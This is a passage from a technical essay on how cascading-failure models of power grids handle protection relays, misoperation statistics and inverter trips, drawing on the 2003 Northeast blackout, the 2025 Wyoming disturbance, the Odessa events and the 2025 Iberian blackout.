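The relay's reach is 200 × cos 55°, or about 115 ohms, at a load angle of 30°, and 200 × cos 45°, or about 141 ohms, at 40°. The circle extends farther in the direction of reactive load, so the relay trips at a higher impedance there.

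Suppose the relay protects a 345 kV line with an emergency rating of 1,500 A, and the voltage sags to 90% of normal. The voltage between one conductor and ground is then 345,000 × 0.9 / √3, or about 179,000 volts. Dividing this by the impedance at the edge of the circle gives the current at which the relay trips. That current is about 1,560 A at a load angle of 30°, just above the emergency rating, and about 1,270 A at 40°, which is 15% below the rating. The table repeats the calculation for other voltages and angles.

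| Load angle | Trip current at 100% voltage | At 90% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2,360 A | 2,120 A | 1,890 A |
| 30° | 1,740 A | 1,560 A | 1,390 A |
| 40° | 1,410 A | 1,270 A | 1,130 A |
| 50° | 1,220 A | 1,090 A | 970 A |

On a normal day, with full voltage and a load angle of 20° or less, this relay leaves the line a wide margin. On a stressed grid, falling voltage and rising reactive flow both reduce that margin. Both happened at Sammis–Star, where the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. At 2,850 A and 90% to 100% of normal voltage, the relay there would have measured 63 to 70 ohms.

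After the blackout, Consumers Power, which maintained the Michigan lines at Argenta, cut the reach of the relays there from 88 ohms to 55, without any repairs. For a given voltage and angle, the trip current is inversely proportional to the reach, so each line can carry 60% more current before its relay trips.

### The same afternoon in the models

The three Ohio lines lost early in the blackout were all below their limits, so OPA could lose them only through random failures. OPA draws these failures independently, with a daily probability for each line of about 0.00005 in the smaller 2019 network. For ten lines that supply one city, the chance that at least three fail at random on the same day is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or once in about 180 million years.

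NERC describes the three trips as "non-random, common mode failures due to unchecked tree growth". To include a common cause in the arithmetic, suppose that on one day in 2,000 the weather is hot and still and the trees are overgrown, and that each of the ten lines then has a one in ten chance of touching a tree. On all other days no line fails. Each line's average failure rate is still 0.00005 a day, but three or more lines now fail on the same day about once in 78 years. A modeller who knew only the average rate could not tell whether to expect this once in 78 years or once in 180 million.

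The Cornell exposure rule doesn't link Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton either, because they have no substation in common. They had the same owner and tree-trimming programme, neither of which appears on a network diagram.

OPA's redispatch would have disconnected customers around Cleveland and Akron soon after 15:41 to bring the Ohio lines back within their limits, which is roughly what the investigators say the operators should have done. Most OPA runs that began with the three tree contacts would therefore end as a local blackout. The cascade would continue only if lines exactly at their limits kept going out, each with probability p1, which ranges from a few in a thousand to one in ten depending on the network. OPA can still produce very large blackouts at a realistic rate, but through a different process from the one in 2003.

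The hidden-failure program of Chen and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. It would have removed Sammis–Star and Dale–West Canton at 15:42, as soon as Sammis–Star was overloaded, but both lines stayed in service for more than 20 minutes. Immediate removal is closer to the later part of the cascade, after 16:05:57, when long-reaching relays took lines out within seconds and nobody had time to respond.

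In the Task Force's simulation of line loadings, the Ohio lines, Muskingum and East Lima–Fostoria Central, were overloaded before they tripped, but the interfaces (sets of lines joining two areas) on the west and north sides of eastern Michigan were not. OPA would have kept those Michigan lines in service because they were below their limits, and the cascade would probably have stopped at the state's western boundary or taken some other path.

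The report is not quite consistent on this. A few pages earlier it says that the zone 2 and 3 relays tripped "after each line overloaded", with no exception for Michigan. That statement may have been written with Ohio in mind, or one line within an interface may have exceeded its rating while the interface as a whole did not. The finding about the interfaces is more specific, and NERC repeats it. It also fits how the relays work. In a severe swing the voltage drops and the load angle shifts, so a relay with a long reach can trip at a current the line could carry safely. The Michigan zone 2 relays also had no deliberate delay that might have let the swing pass.

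**Voltage.** The DC load flow leaves out voltage drops and reactive power, so it cannot distinguish between the columns or the rows of the table above. At 90% voltage and a load angle of 40°, the relay trips at 1,270 A, when the line is delivering only about 520 MW of real power. A DC model would translate the line's 1,500 A rating into a limit of about 900 MW and record the line as 58% loaded. OPA would not count it as overloaded, and the load-dependent curve would give it the lowest possible probability of a false trip.

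Solving the full alternating-current equations supplies the missing voltage but isn't enough. Thorp and Wang solved them in their New York study, and their programs had each line's apparent impedance. But with a 200-ohm reach and 90% voltage, the flat part of their curve gives the same small trip probability to a line carrying 300 A and to one carrying 1,300 A at 40°, although the real relay on the second line would trip as soon as its timer ran out. The curve was designed for jammed timers. The programs already had the numbers to calculate when a working relay with a long reach would trip.

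Sammis–Star's loading passed 110% by 15:55 and reached 130% just before the trip. On the load-dependent curve of Chen and colleagues, which reaches certainty at 1.4 times a line's limit, those loadings give trip probabilities of about 0.26 and 0.75. The curve thus describes a line that holds at a modest overload and trips when the overload gets worse, without using any voltages or relay settings. It also gets the general direction right, since relays made healthy lines more likely to trip as the load on them grew, which pushed more load onto the rest.

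Two of its limits show up in the same event. The printed procedure trips overloaded lines before it can use the slope, and it never lets a relay trip falsely once that relay has held through an exposure. Sammis–Star shares the Star substation with Star–South Canton, so the loss of Star–South Canton exposed the Sammis–Star relay by 15:41, and the relay held. Under this rule the relay could not trip falsely after that, but it did 24 minutes later, when the load had grown. Only the separate overload rule would remove the line.

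The Michigan lines were below their limits, so the curve gives each a 0.01 chance of tripping falsely. Once Argenta–Battle Creek had tripped, the exposure rule would correctly have exposed Argenta–Tompkins and Battle Creek–Oneida, each of which shares a substation with it. But the model treats the two trips as independent, so the chance of both is 0.01², or one in 10,000. In the blackout, both lines tripped within 0.6 seconds of Argenta–Battle Creek. If the relays on neighbouring lines follow the same setting rule, the stress that trips one is likely to trip the others, so multiplying their probabilities greatly understates the danger. The rule also would not have exposed Argenta–Battle Creek itself, because that line shares no substation with the 345 kV lines that had tripped in Ohio.

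The Task Force criticized the zone 3 relays mostly for their speed. In under five minutes, they tripped a set of lines that might otherwise have lasted 20 minutes each. OPA has no clock within the day, so it treats a line that sags into a tree after 20 minutes and a line that a relay opens after one second as the same event. A modeller can lower p1 to represent better relay settings, but cannot use the model to test whether operators would have had time to act.

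### Were the zone 3 trips hidden failures?

The relays at Sammis and Argenta did not have hidden failures under Tamronglak's original definition, which requires a permanent defect. They had no defect and would have passed a test on 13 August, the day before the blackout. Their long reaches were also deliberate. The one at Sammis was meant to cover for a stuck breaker at Star. It is also hard to call the weakness hidden, because the industry knew about it. The Task Force notes that a few lines had zone 3 settings with so little margin that heavy load alone could trip them in an extreme emergency, and that many regions had stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above for this reason.

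The relays can also be counted as hidden failures if they are judged by what they did rather than by their condition. Like other hidden failures, each one went unnoticed for years and then, because of outages elsewhere, disconnected a line that had no fault. Oak Ridge's account from the 1990s included inappropriate settings, and Elizondo de la Garza counted the Mill Creek–Antelope trip of July 1996, which was almost the same event. The Task Force's 2004 report found that the protection settings in the region were not coordinated to reduce the likelihood of a cascade, "nor were they intended to do so". Each setting made sense for its own line, but the flaw was in how the settings behaved together under a load nobody had planned for, and the operators who needed to know about that flaw were unaware of it.

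Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them changes how many blackouts are counted as "involving hidden failures". For a simulation, the label matters less than whether the failure could have been predicted from available information. A model can only represent the slow breaker in Akron, like the corroded connector of 1996, as a probability. The reach of the Sammis relay was on file, and a model that treated its trip as a 1% accident would be wrong both on an ordinary day, when the trip was very unlikely, and at 16:05:57, when it was certain.

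### Attempts to reproduce 2003

Papers on cascade models cite the 2003 blackout more readily than they simulate it. *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) begins with the blackout, which it attributes to relays cutting overloaded branches and to operators' poor awareness. It then compares models by the initial disturbances they identify as critical and by the cascades that follow. Its summary of the blackout omits relays that cut branches without an overload, as happened in Michigan. It is unclear whether anyone has run OPA or a hidden-failure program on the eastern grid as it stood that afternoon.

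Some models contain individual features of the event. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* describes a simulator that estimates how long an overloaded line takes to disconnect, which OPA cannot do. Its sample cascade starts with outages that leave a single overloaded path between generators in the north of a model network and customers in the southeast, much like Sammis–Star's position after 15:41. But in that run the simulator tracks only real power, so it could not represent a relay that trips on low voltage.

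COSMIC, the dynamic simulator, comes closer to the way the 2003 cascade unfolded. In one example from *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, two lines go out on a 39-bus network and the currents swing back and forth across a relay's limit. Because the relay has a time delay, the first trip comes only after about 55 seconds. In another example, on 2,383 buses, failures come slowly at first and then accelerate, and some of the buses with low voltage or frequency are far from the original outages. The cascade in Ohio and Michigan also accelerated, with an hour of separate trips followed by a collapse in minutes. Only the overall pattern is similar, though. The networks are different, and the version of COSMIC that Cotilla-Sanchez later compared with a simpler simulator had no zone 3 relays.

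The investigators built a detailed dynamic simulation that closely matched the recorded flows and voltages up to 16:10:40, but they were reconstructing a known sequence of events.

The results of a cascade model of that afternoon would depend on which line ratings it used. FirstEnergy rated Sammis–Star at 1,310 MVA in an emergency. Its neighbour AEP and the two regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA, and investigators could not establish when or why FirstEnergy had changed the figure. The final current on the line, 2,850 A, was 130% of the first rating and 158% of the second. On the load-dependent curve, the line would have a 75% chance of tripping at 130% and would be certain to trip at 158%.

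## What changes when modellers use real relay records and settings?

Utilities keep records of how often relays go wrong and the settings of individual relays, neither of which the Cornell programs or OPA used. The records can replace an assumed trip probability with a measured one, but they come mostly from ordinary days. The settings are useful only if the program also has the right voltages and currents. In at least two large western disturbances, the models in use were badly wrong about the state of the grid.

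### Counting misoperations

NERC tracks a yearly misoperation rate for each of its regions. The rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment*, 2025). Most operations are correct trips for real faults. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%, up from 41 in 1,208, or 3.4%, in the previous quarter.

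Misoperation rates are somewhat higher in other regions. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations (7.2%) in 2024 for its region, which covers parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. The rate there was above 11% from 2016 to 2019. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, puts the 2024 rate further west in the Midwest at nearly 6%. The 10% that Barnes and colleagues cited in 2021 is therefore probably too high for today's grid.

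| Region and period | Misoperation rate | Share from incorrect settings | Share from relay failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, 2024 | 4.55% | 41% | 14% |
| West, last quarter of 2025 | 4.3% | 32% | 21% |
| ReliabilityFirst region, 2024 | 7.2% | 17% | 22% |

The first row comes from WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). A modeller can see only some of the causes in advance. A simulation can reproduce a trip caused by a wrong setting if the utility's files contain the same wrong setting, but not one caused by a hardware failure or by an error that a technician left behind (an "as-left" error), like the shorting bars at Volney. In the last quarter of 2025, the West had 17 misoperations from incorrect settings, 11 from relay failures and 10 from as-left errors. Even settings files that matched every relay would have covered only about a third of that quarter's misoperations.

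### Why the rate says little about a stressed grid

The misoperation rate differs from the probability p in the hidden-failure models, which is the chance that an exposed relay trips falsely. The denominator of p should include every relay that was exposed and correctly did not trip, but nobody reports those cases because nothing happened.

p can be estimated roughly from the western records. Six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips, which leaves 47 unnecessary trips. If each of the 1,223 operations exposed six neighbouring relays, there were about 7,300 exposures, and p is about 0.6%. With two neighbours it would be 1.9%, and with ten 0.4%. Some of the 47 trips may have happened with no fault nearby, which would lower these estimates. This calculation supports the order of magnitude of Chen and colleagues' 0.01 better than their own, which assumed that a cascade could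 start sixty times a second.

A false-trip probability estimated from relay records is an average over mostly quiet days. Suppose the true probability is 0.5% in ordinary conditions and 30% on a severely stressed grid, and that one exposure in a thousand happens under severe stress. The average is then 0.53%, which nobody looking at the records would distinguish from 0.5%. The chance of five false trips in a row under stress is about 0.24%, whereas a modeller using the average would calculate 4 in a trillion. The error is worse when relays share a setting rule, as happened on the Michigan lines in 2003.

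The count also leaves out trips that spread a blackout while the relays work as designed. On 13 November 2025 the utility PacifiCorp opened the 500 kV Aeolus–Clover line in Wyoming for planned work. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), written with NERC, reports that voltage at the Aeolus substation then fell to 28% of normal in under 0.4 seconds, and the remaining 500 kV line there tripped on zone 1. Thirteen more lines tripped on zone 1 in the next quarter of a second. An island formed around northeast Wyoming and western South Dakota and collapsed within six seconds, and about 250,000 customers lost power.

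The extremely low voltage caused those fourteen trips, and WECC classes all of them as correct. Adding them to the count of operations would, if anything, lower the misoperation rate. Misoperations are green on the dashboard for that quarter, although the same disturbance turned several other indicators red.

Misoperations look more common when counted by event. According to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*, NERC found them in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024, or 57%, and in 46 of 70 in 2023. If each operation had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an event would need about 16 operations to have a 57% chance of including a misoperation. Some events may be that large, but selection is the more likely explanation, because a fault that relays clear properly seldom becomes a reportable event, while a misoperation can turn the same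 fault into one. The 57% therefore can't be read as the probability of misoperation under stress either.

NERC seems to accept that the misoperation rate has limits. One of its working groups is preparing an annual analysis of misoperations, which NERC (2026) describes as a "deep dive" for protection engineers and "not a metric-based report".

### From records to a hidden-failure probability

*Risk Assessment of Power System Catastrophic Failures*, a 2003 Virginia Tech dissertation, sets out a step-by-step method for directly estimating the probability of a relay hidden failure and proposes a dynamic event tree for the risk of a large blackout. It applies the method to the reduced 179-bus model of the western grid and looks for weak links in the California part. It also proposes a database of misoperations to provide the records that hidden-failure analysis needs.

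Mili, Qiu and Phadke (2004), in *Risk assessment of catastrophic failures in electric power systems*, calculate a conditional risk, the probability of a catastrophic failure given a fault on a particular line. The weak links are the lines with the highest conditional risk. The method follows sequences of line trips that end in voltage collapse and leaves out dynamic instability. They demonstrated it on networks of 7 and 61 buses.

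Such estimates are difficult to make even with good records. To measure p for one relay, an engineer would count the faults inside its region of vulnerability and the false trips that followed. If there were two such faults a year and no false trips in ten years, the engineer could say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 14%. Pooling a thousand relays narrows the range a great deal, but it assumes that the relays are alike, and in particular that they are exposed equally often.

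That assumption is doubtful for permanent defects. A jammed timer stays jammed until a nearby fault or a test reveals it, so p for such failures is the fraction of relays with an undiscovered defect. If relays were never tested and each developed a defect about once in 200 years, a relay with two nearby faults a year would be defective about 0.25% of the time. A relay with one nearby fault every ten years would be defective nearly 5% of the time, about 19 times as often. The relays with the least informative records are therefore the most likely to fail when a rare event exposes them. Routine tests reduce this gap but don't close it, because they miss some defects, such as the corroded connector in Oregon in 1996.

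### Reconstructing 2003 and 1996

The Task Force's dynamic simulation of the 2003 blackout included relay models and advanced in steps of a quarter of a cycle, about four milliseconds. Such a simulation can track the apparent impedance at each relay as voltages swing, start a timer when the impedance enters a zone, and stop the timer if the impedance leaves. A one-second zone 3 delay lasts 240 steps.

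The simulation closely matched the recordings up to 16:10:40, almost five minutes after Sammis–Star tripped. This is good evidence that the investigators had the voltages and currents about right until then, although they did not have to predict which lines would go out.

The first attempts to simulate the western blackout of 10 August 1996 failed in a more basic way. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, compared recordings of the event with simulations that used the industry's standard models. Power oscillations died away in the simulations but grew in the real grid.

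A small error in a model can produce this difference. If each swing is 95% as large as the one before, the oscillation shrinks to about 5% of its first size after 60 swings. If each swing is 105% as large, it grows to almost 19 times its first size. A simulation that used 95% when the true figure was 105% would show no relay near its trip region and would miss the blackout, even if its relay settings were complete and correct.

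Regulators are still working on this problem. NERC has requested approval of a revised standard for validating steady-state and dynamic grid models, according to a February 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026).

The Wyoming blackout of 2025 shows how such errors arise in daily practice. PacifiCorp had simulated the loss of the Aeolus–Clover line before opening it, with a program that tests possible outages against live data. The program solved the case and raised no alarm. WECC found two separate reasons:

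- Generators can supply only so much reactive power, but 43% of the units in the program had no such limit or were not set to respect one. The simulated units supplied whatever the case required, and the voltage at Aeolus settled at 450 kV. In the real grid it fell to 138 kV.
- Even 450 kV was low enough to count as a violation. The company had never switched on the low-voltage alarms for those substations after commissioning them in 2020.

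At the same current, a drop from 450 to 138 kV cuts the apparent impedance by more than two thirds. Even a program that had every zone 1 relay setting in Wyoming would have predicted no trips if it had used the simulated voltage.

Automatic schemes also change state during the day. The Aeolus substation had a special protection system that would normally have tripped wind generation after the loss of a 500 kV line. Before the switching, PacifiCorp raised the scheme's threshold so that it wouldn't act, in line with its manual. SPP and RC West, the two organisations that oversee reliability in the area, didn't know. SPP assumed in its studies that the scheme was ready, and saw no problem. RC West did see low voltages in its results, but its staff had lost confidence in the program. It had failed to solve cases in this area about 64 times in the previous two months, and offline studies had then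 found nothing wrong.

### Simulators with relay logic

Few commercial programs combine dynamic simulation with protection. Barnes and colleagues attribute this partly to the mathematics. Each relay trip is a sudden jump in the equations, after which the solver may fail to find a solution. Modellers also need relay settings and the arrangement of breakers inside each substation, which ordinary power-flow models don't contain. COSMIC does combine dynamic simulation with protection, though the tests by Cotilla-Sanchez used only simple distance relays.

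Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, built a dynamic model with fuller relay logic, covering lines, transformers and generators, and ran it on a model of the grid around Washington, D.C. Each relay trips only when all its conditions hold. A hidden failure removes one of those conditions, so the relay trips in more situations. A directional overcurrent relay, for example, should trip only when a large current flows in a certain direction. If the contact that checks direction gets stuck, the relay trips on a large current in either direction.

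The program picks the defective relays at random before the run starts, and everything afterwards is deterministic. This is closer to the original definition of a hidden failure than the Cornell rule, which makes a new random draw each time a relay is exposed. A defective relay stays defective throughout the run, and whether it acts depends on what it measures, so the modeller does not have to decide whether a relay that held once can trip later.

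Meyur compared how one 500 kV line responded to three severe disturbances. The line tripped in two of them and held in the third, even though its flow was highest in the third. In the two where it tripped, the voltage at the end of the line had dropped far enough to bring the apparent impedance into the relay's trip region. A model that trips lines on overload would have removed the line in the wrong case. Meyur thus reproduced the mechanism seen in Michigan in 2003 on a network with relay settings in the program.

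When Meyur raised the probability of a hidden defect in line relays from 0.2% to 65%, the cascades after the most damaging disturbances became smaller. With so many defective relays, many lines tripped at once and cut off a large amount of load. The remaining generators had less to supply and stayed in step with each other. Meyur calls 65% an extremely pessimistic figure even for the worst-maintained grid, so the result doesn't mean real defects are useful.

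Bae and Thorp proved that a more reliable relay cannot make a blackout more likely, but this result does not always hold in a dynamic simulation, where an early trip can prevent a later collapse.

Meyur ran each case only 20 times, which is a weakness. At a defect probability of 0.2%, about 96% of relays are healthy in all 20 runs, so the results for realistic probabilities include very few combinations of defects. The paper also finds that a DC model underestimates the number of outages, but some of that gap may arise because its DC model trips lines by a different rule, based on the voltage angle between their ends.

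In *A Linear AC Power-Flow-Based Cascading Failure Model Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power and Energy Society, Jin, Li and colleagues accept a static model to gain speed. They replace the alternating-current equations with linear ones that, unlike the DC load flow, keep voltage and reactive power. On four test networks of 39 to 1,354 buses, nearly all voltage errors were within 2% of nominal. Errors in line loading stayed within 10%, or 15% under extremely heavy load. Solving the largest network a thousand times took 17 seconds, compared with 35 for the full equations and 13 for the DC load flow.

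With the voltages, the program can disconnect customers where the voltage is too low, as automatic devices do. On the 118-bus network, this produced larger blackouts than a DC-based model did. Shedding load by optimization, as OPA does, produced smaller blackouts. Jin and colleagues suggest that optimization gives the simulated operators better judgement than real ones have, but concede that it is hard to tell which model is closer to reality.

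Jin and colleagues model line relays more simply than their paper's emphasis on protection suggests. A single formula represents distance relays and other devices, using the line's short-term capacity and its flow before and after an outage. The formula doesn't use the voltage, although the program has just calculated it, so the program would assess a line like the one in Meyur's simulation by its flow alone. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the program can also miss a collapse that would leave the full equations without a solution, because its linear equations always have one.

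### The loadability rule

After 2003, NERC wrote a standard, PRC-023, on how much load a relay must tolerate. Hargrave (2026), in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, lists its sixth version. Under the standard's best-known criterion, a relay on a transmission line must not trip when the line carries up to 150% of its emergency rating, at 85% of normal voltage and a load angle of 30°.

The invented 345 kV line from the discussion of 2003 had an emergency rating of 1,500 A and a relay reach of 200 ohms at 85°. Under the rule, its relay must not trip at 2,250 A. At 85% voltage, about 169,000 volts to ground, that current gives an apparent impedance of 75 ohms. The edge of the trip circle at 30° must lie inside 75 ohms, so the maximum reach is 75 ohms divided by cos 55°, or about 131 ohms. The old setting would have tripped at about 1,480 A under the same conditions, just below the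 line's emergency rating.

A relay that met this criterion would probably not have tripped Sammis–Star. With FirstEnergy's emergency rating of 2,193 A, the edge of the circle at 30° could be no further out than 51 ohms, and the line's impedance just before it tripped was roughly 63 to 70 ohms. But the margin depends on the load angle and the rating. At 40° the edge of the same circle is at about 63 ohms. With the lower rating that the neighbouring utility used, the edge at 30° would also be at about 63 ohms.

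The standard deals well with the failure that investigators had seen, in which a relay mistakes a heavy load at moderately low voltage for a distant fault. It does this by testing each relay at one voltage and one angle. The table shows how low the voltage must fall before the relay on the invented line trips at the emergency rating of 1,500 A, with the old reach and the longest reach the rule allows.

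| Load angle | Reach of 200 ohms | Reach of 131 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 64% | 42% |
| 30° | 86% | 57% |
| 40° | Trips even at full voltage | 70% |
| 50° | Trips even at full voltage | 81% |

The new setting is much safer in every row, but it can still disconnect a line within its rating if the voltage falls and the load angle widens together, as they do when a grid runs short of reactive power. A relay with a shorter reach than the one at Sammis may also no longer cover for a stuck breaker at the next substation. WECC regards failures to trip as more serious than unnecessary trips, because the fault stays on the grid for longer and remote protection has to clear it. Six failures to trip in one quarter was more than usual.

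A researcher without access to relay settings can also use the standard to estimate the earliest point at which a compliant relay would trip, by assuming that every relay just meets the rule. Jin and colleagues do something similar with a margin of 115%, taken from an early version of the standard. They argue that errors of up to 15% in line loading therefore don't matter, as long as the program flags every line that reaches its emergency rating. Their argument holds near the voltage for which the standard sets the margin. At 28% voltage, however, a relay set exactly to the 150% criterion would trip at about half the line's emergency rating, and the program would not flag the line. The method also fails for relays that don't comply with the standard, and incorrect settings are still a leading cause of misoperations.

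The Wyoming lines tripped on zone 1, the shortest zone, so long reaches were not the problem there. Keeping the lines in service probably would not have helped. The power a line can carry falls with the square of the voltage, so with both ends at 28% of normal voltage, a line could carry only about 8% of its normal maximum. The harder cases are between about 55% and 80% of normal voltage. In that range a grid may still recover if its lines stay in service, but the rule still permits relays to trip them at the wider load angles.

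## What have inverters and data centres shown about controls that modellers cannot see into?

Since 2016, ordinary faults elsewhere on the grid have repeatedly caused solar plants and data centres to disconnect together, hundreds of megawatts at a time. Grid operators' planning models did not predict these losses, mostly because they left out the control software that disconnected the equipment. That software belongs to a manufacturer or an owner, so a modeller can't look up its rule the way one could look up the reach of the Sammis relay. But engineers wrote it, and investigators have usually been able to work out afterwards what most of it did. That may not be possible with a trained neural network.

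### Why software sets an inverter's response

An inverter turns the direct current from a solar panel or battery into alternating current by switching transistors thousands of times a second. A conventional generator has a heavy spinning magnet, and its response to a fault depends largely on its mass and windings. An inverter has no spinning mass, and its transistors overheat at currents only a little above their rating, so software sets how much current the inverter injects and when it stops.

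To stay in step with the grid, the inverter has to track the phase of the grid's voltage, which is the position of the voltage wave within its cycle. It does this with a phase-locked loop (PLL), an algorithm that keeps adjusting an internal wave to match the measured one. The rate at which the phase advances gives the frequency.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes three inverter modes. In continuous operation, the inverter injects current. In momentary cessation, it stops injecting but stays connected, and resumes soon after the voltage recovers. Most inverters then in service entered momentary cessation whenever the voltage left the range from 90% to 110% of normal. After a trip, an inverter typically waits five minutes before it restarts.

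### The Blue Cut fire, 2016

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused fifteen faults on high-voltage lines, and relays cleared all of them normally. One fault, a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line, lasted two and a half cycles, or about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants over a wide area then cut their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid.

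About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that tripped after calculating a grid frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. A fault abruptly shifts the phase of the voltage, and a PLL registers the shift as a change in frequency. At 60 Hz the phase advances 360° in each cycle. If a fault sets the wave back by 18° within one cycle, the phase advances only 342°, which looks like 57 Hz. The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading.

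The setting came from a misreading of PRC-024, a NERC standard on generator protection. A table in the standard had the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz for the western grid. NERC treats 57 Hz as the point beyond which a plant may trip if its equipment needs protecting, but the manufacturer and the plants' developer read the table as an instruction to trip. The affected inverters shared the setting, so this was a common-mode failure, like the long relay reaches in Michigan in 2003.

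Roughly 450 MW more went into momentary cessation and took about two minutes to return to full output. Another 100 MW or so tripped on overcurrent on the direct-current side, and the manufacturers did not yet know why when NERC published its report the following June.

Planners had not foreseen this. Once they knew what to look for, Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator counted eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017, with losses from 30 MW to 1,178 MW.

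The manufacturers found the false frequency by playing the recorded voltage waves back into their own inverters, one model of which read close to 57 Hz. The grid simulation that NERC's task force ran could not represent this error, and the task force left it out on the assumption that new settings would remove it. The manufacturer had agreed to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds, which is much longer than a fault lasting a twentieth of a second.

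The task force did simulate momentary cessation, using a model of the western grid on a day of record solar output. In the simulation, a fault at one large substation pulled the voltage below 90% at plants producing 7,198 MW. The task force compared two runs that differed only in an inverter setting. When all of those plants tripped, the frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough for automatic devices to start disconnecting customers. When they paused and returned to full output within a second, it fell only to about 59.84 Hz.

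To model a worst case, the task force gave every inverter the same settings. In its simulation of the actual 500 kV fault, 4,013 MW went into momentary cessation, nearly nine times the real figure. Some of that gap comes from the higher solar output in the simulation, and the rest comes from the coarse guesses modellers have to make when they don't know what each plant's software does.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

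On 9 May 2021 a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and relays cleared the resulting fault in three cycles. The station lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost another 1,112 MW, and wind plants lost 36 MW.

NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) breaks down the lost solar output by cause and lists which causes of tripping each kind of simulation can represent. Most planning studies use positive-sequence simulation, which replaces the three phases of the grid with one balanced equivalent and advances in steps of a quarter of a cycle. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms on each phase, in steps of microseconds.

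| Cause of the lost solar output | MW | Positive-sequence | EMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLL lost synchronism | 389 | No | Yes |
| Brief overvoltage at the inverter | 269 | No | Yes |
| Momentary cessation, with slow recovery | 153 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Brief overvoltage at a feeder relay | 147 | No | Yes |
| False low frequency at the inverter | 48 | No | Yes |
| Low frequency at a feeder relay | 21 | No | No |
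| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | | |

Positive-sequence programs cannot represent the causes of 874 MW, or 79%, of the solar loss, so even a planning model with every parameter filled in correctly would have missed most of the event. The only cause that neither positive-sequence nor EMT programs cover is an ordinary protection relay on a feeder, because EMT programs have few relay models.

The 389 MW came from one manufacturer's inverters, which shut down when the phase of the voltage shifted, typically by 10°. The manufacturer told investigators that other functions protect the equipment well enough, and it ships new inverters with this trip disabled. At existing plants it removes the trip only if the owner asks. The inverters that tripped on overvoltage reacted to peaks of 130% of normal voltage lasting a few milliseconds, whereas the PRC-024 limits apply to averaged values at the plant's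 connection to the grid. In most cases the voltage there had stayed within the range in which a plant should not trip.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's grid, had studied faults of this type, and its models had shown no such loss. It represented 16 of the 18 affected solar plants with generic models from a standard library. It also held EMT models for 15 of the 18 but had not validated them. When ERCOT tested the models it held with high voltages and sudden phase shifts, they did not reproduce the trips at several plants. The trip thresholds, time limits and hard-coded logic seem to have been missing from the files that the owners and manufacturers supplied. An EMT program can calculate the wave that sets off a trip, but it can simulate the trip only if the model includes the rule that causes it.

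Many plant owners did not know their inverters had reacted until ERCOT asked. Several said their plants "operated as designed", as the zone 3 relays had in 2003. One plant's feeder relays tripped at 120% of normal voltage, exactly the limit in the standard, and the owner could not say what equipment they were protecting. Such trips were also missing from the misoperation statistics, because the reporting standard did not cover protection that trips unexpectedly for a fault outside the plant.

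Investigators came across two other behaviours that ERCOT had not known about or expected:

- One manufacturer's inverters stop switching after a trip but leave their output capacitors connected, to spare the circuit breaker. Each inverter then supplies about 0.8 MVAr of reactive power, so a plant with 50 of them would push about 40 MVAr into the grid with no means of adjusting it.
- Six minutes after the fault, the frequency rose slightly above the band in which plants need not respond. A 100 MW plant should have cut its output by about 0.4 MW. Some plants made large cuts instead, apparently because of faults in their frequency controls or conflicts between different controls.

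Solar plants near Odessa lost output again on 4 June 2022, after another fault at a power station. NERC's report put the total loss at 2,555 MW, of which 1,711 MW was solar. According to E&E News, nine of the solar units that had gone offline in 2021 stopped or cut their output again. However, the largest group of causes was overcurrent trips inside the inverters, which do not appear among the causes for 2021. A modeller who had added every trip on the 2021 list to the planning model would still have underestimated the 2022 event.

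The problem also continued in the West. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four events between March and June 2024. Each began with a fault that relays cleared properly. The first three events cut generation by 1,046 MW, 532 MW and 698 MW.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of overvoltage trips cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. It was the first of its kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A cascade model built on the DC load flow could not reproduce this event, because it holds voltages constant.

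Lightly loaded high-voltage lines raise the voltage, and generators hold it down by absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules let renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 MVAr at 100 MW would absorb 10 MVAr at 50 MW and none after it trips. Each plant that reduced its output or disconnected therefore pushed the voltage up for the others.

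From 12:32 about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced their output, and the voltage began to climb. ENTSO-E identifies three main disconnections:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind, photovoltaic and solar-thermal generation in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW of photovoltaic and solar-thermal generation in Badajoz.
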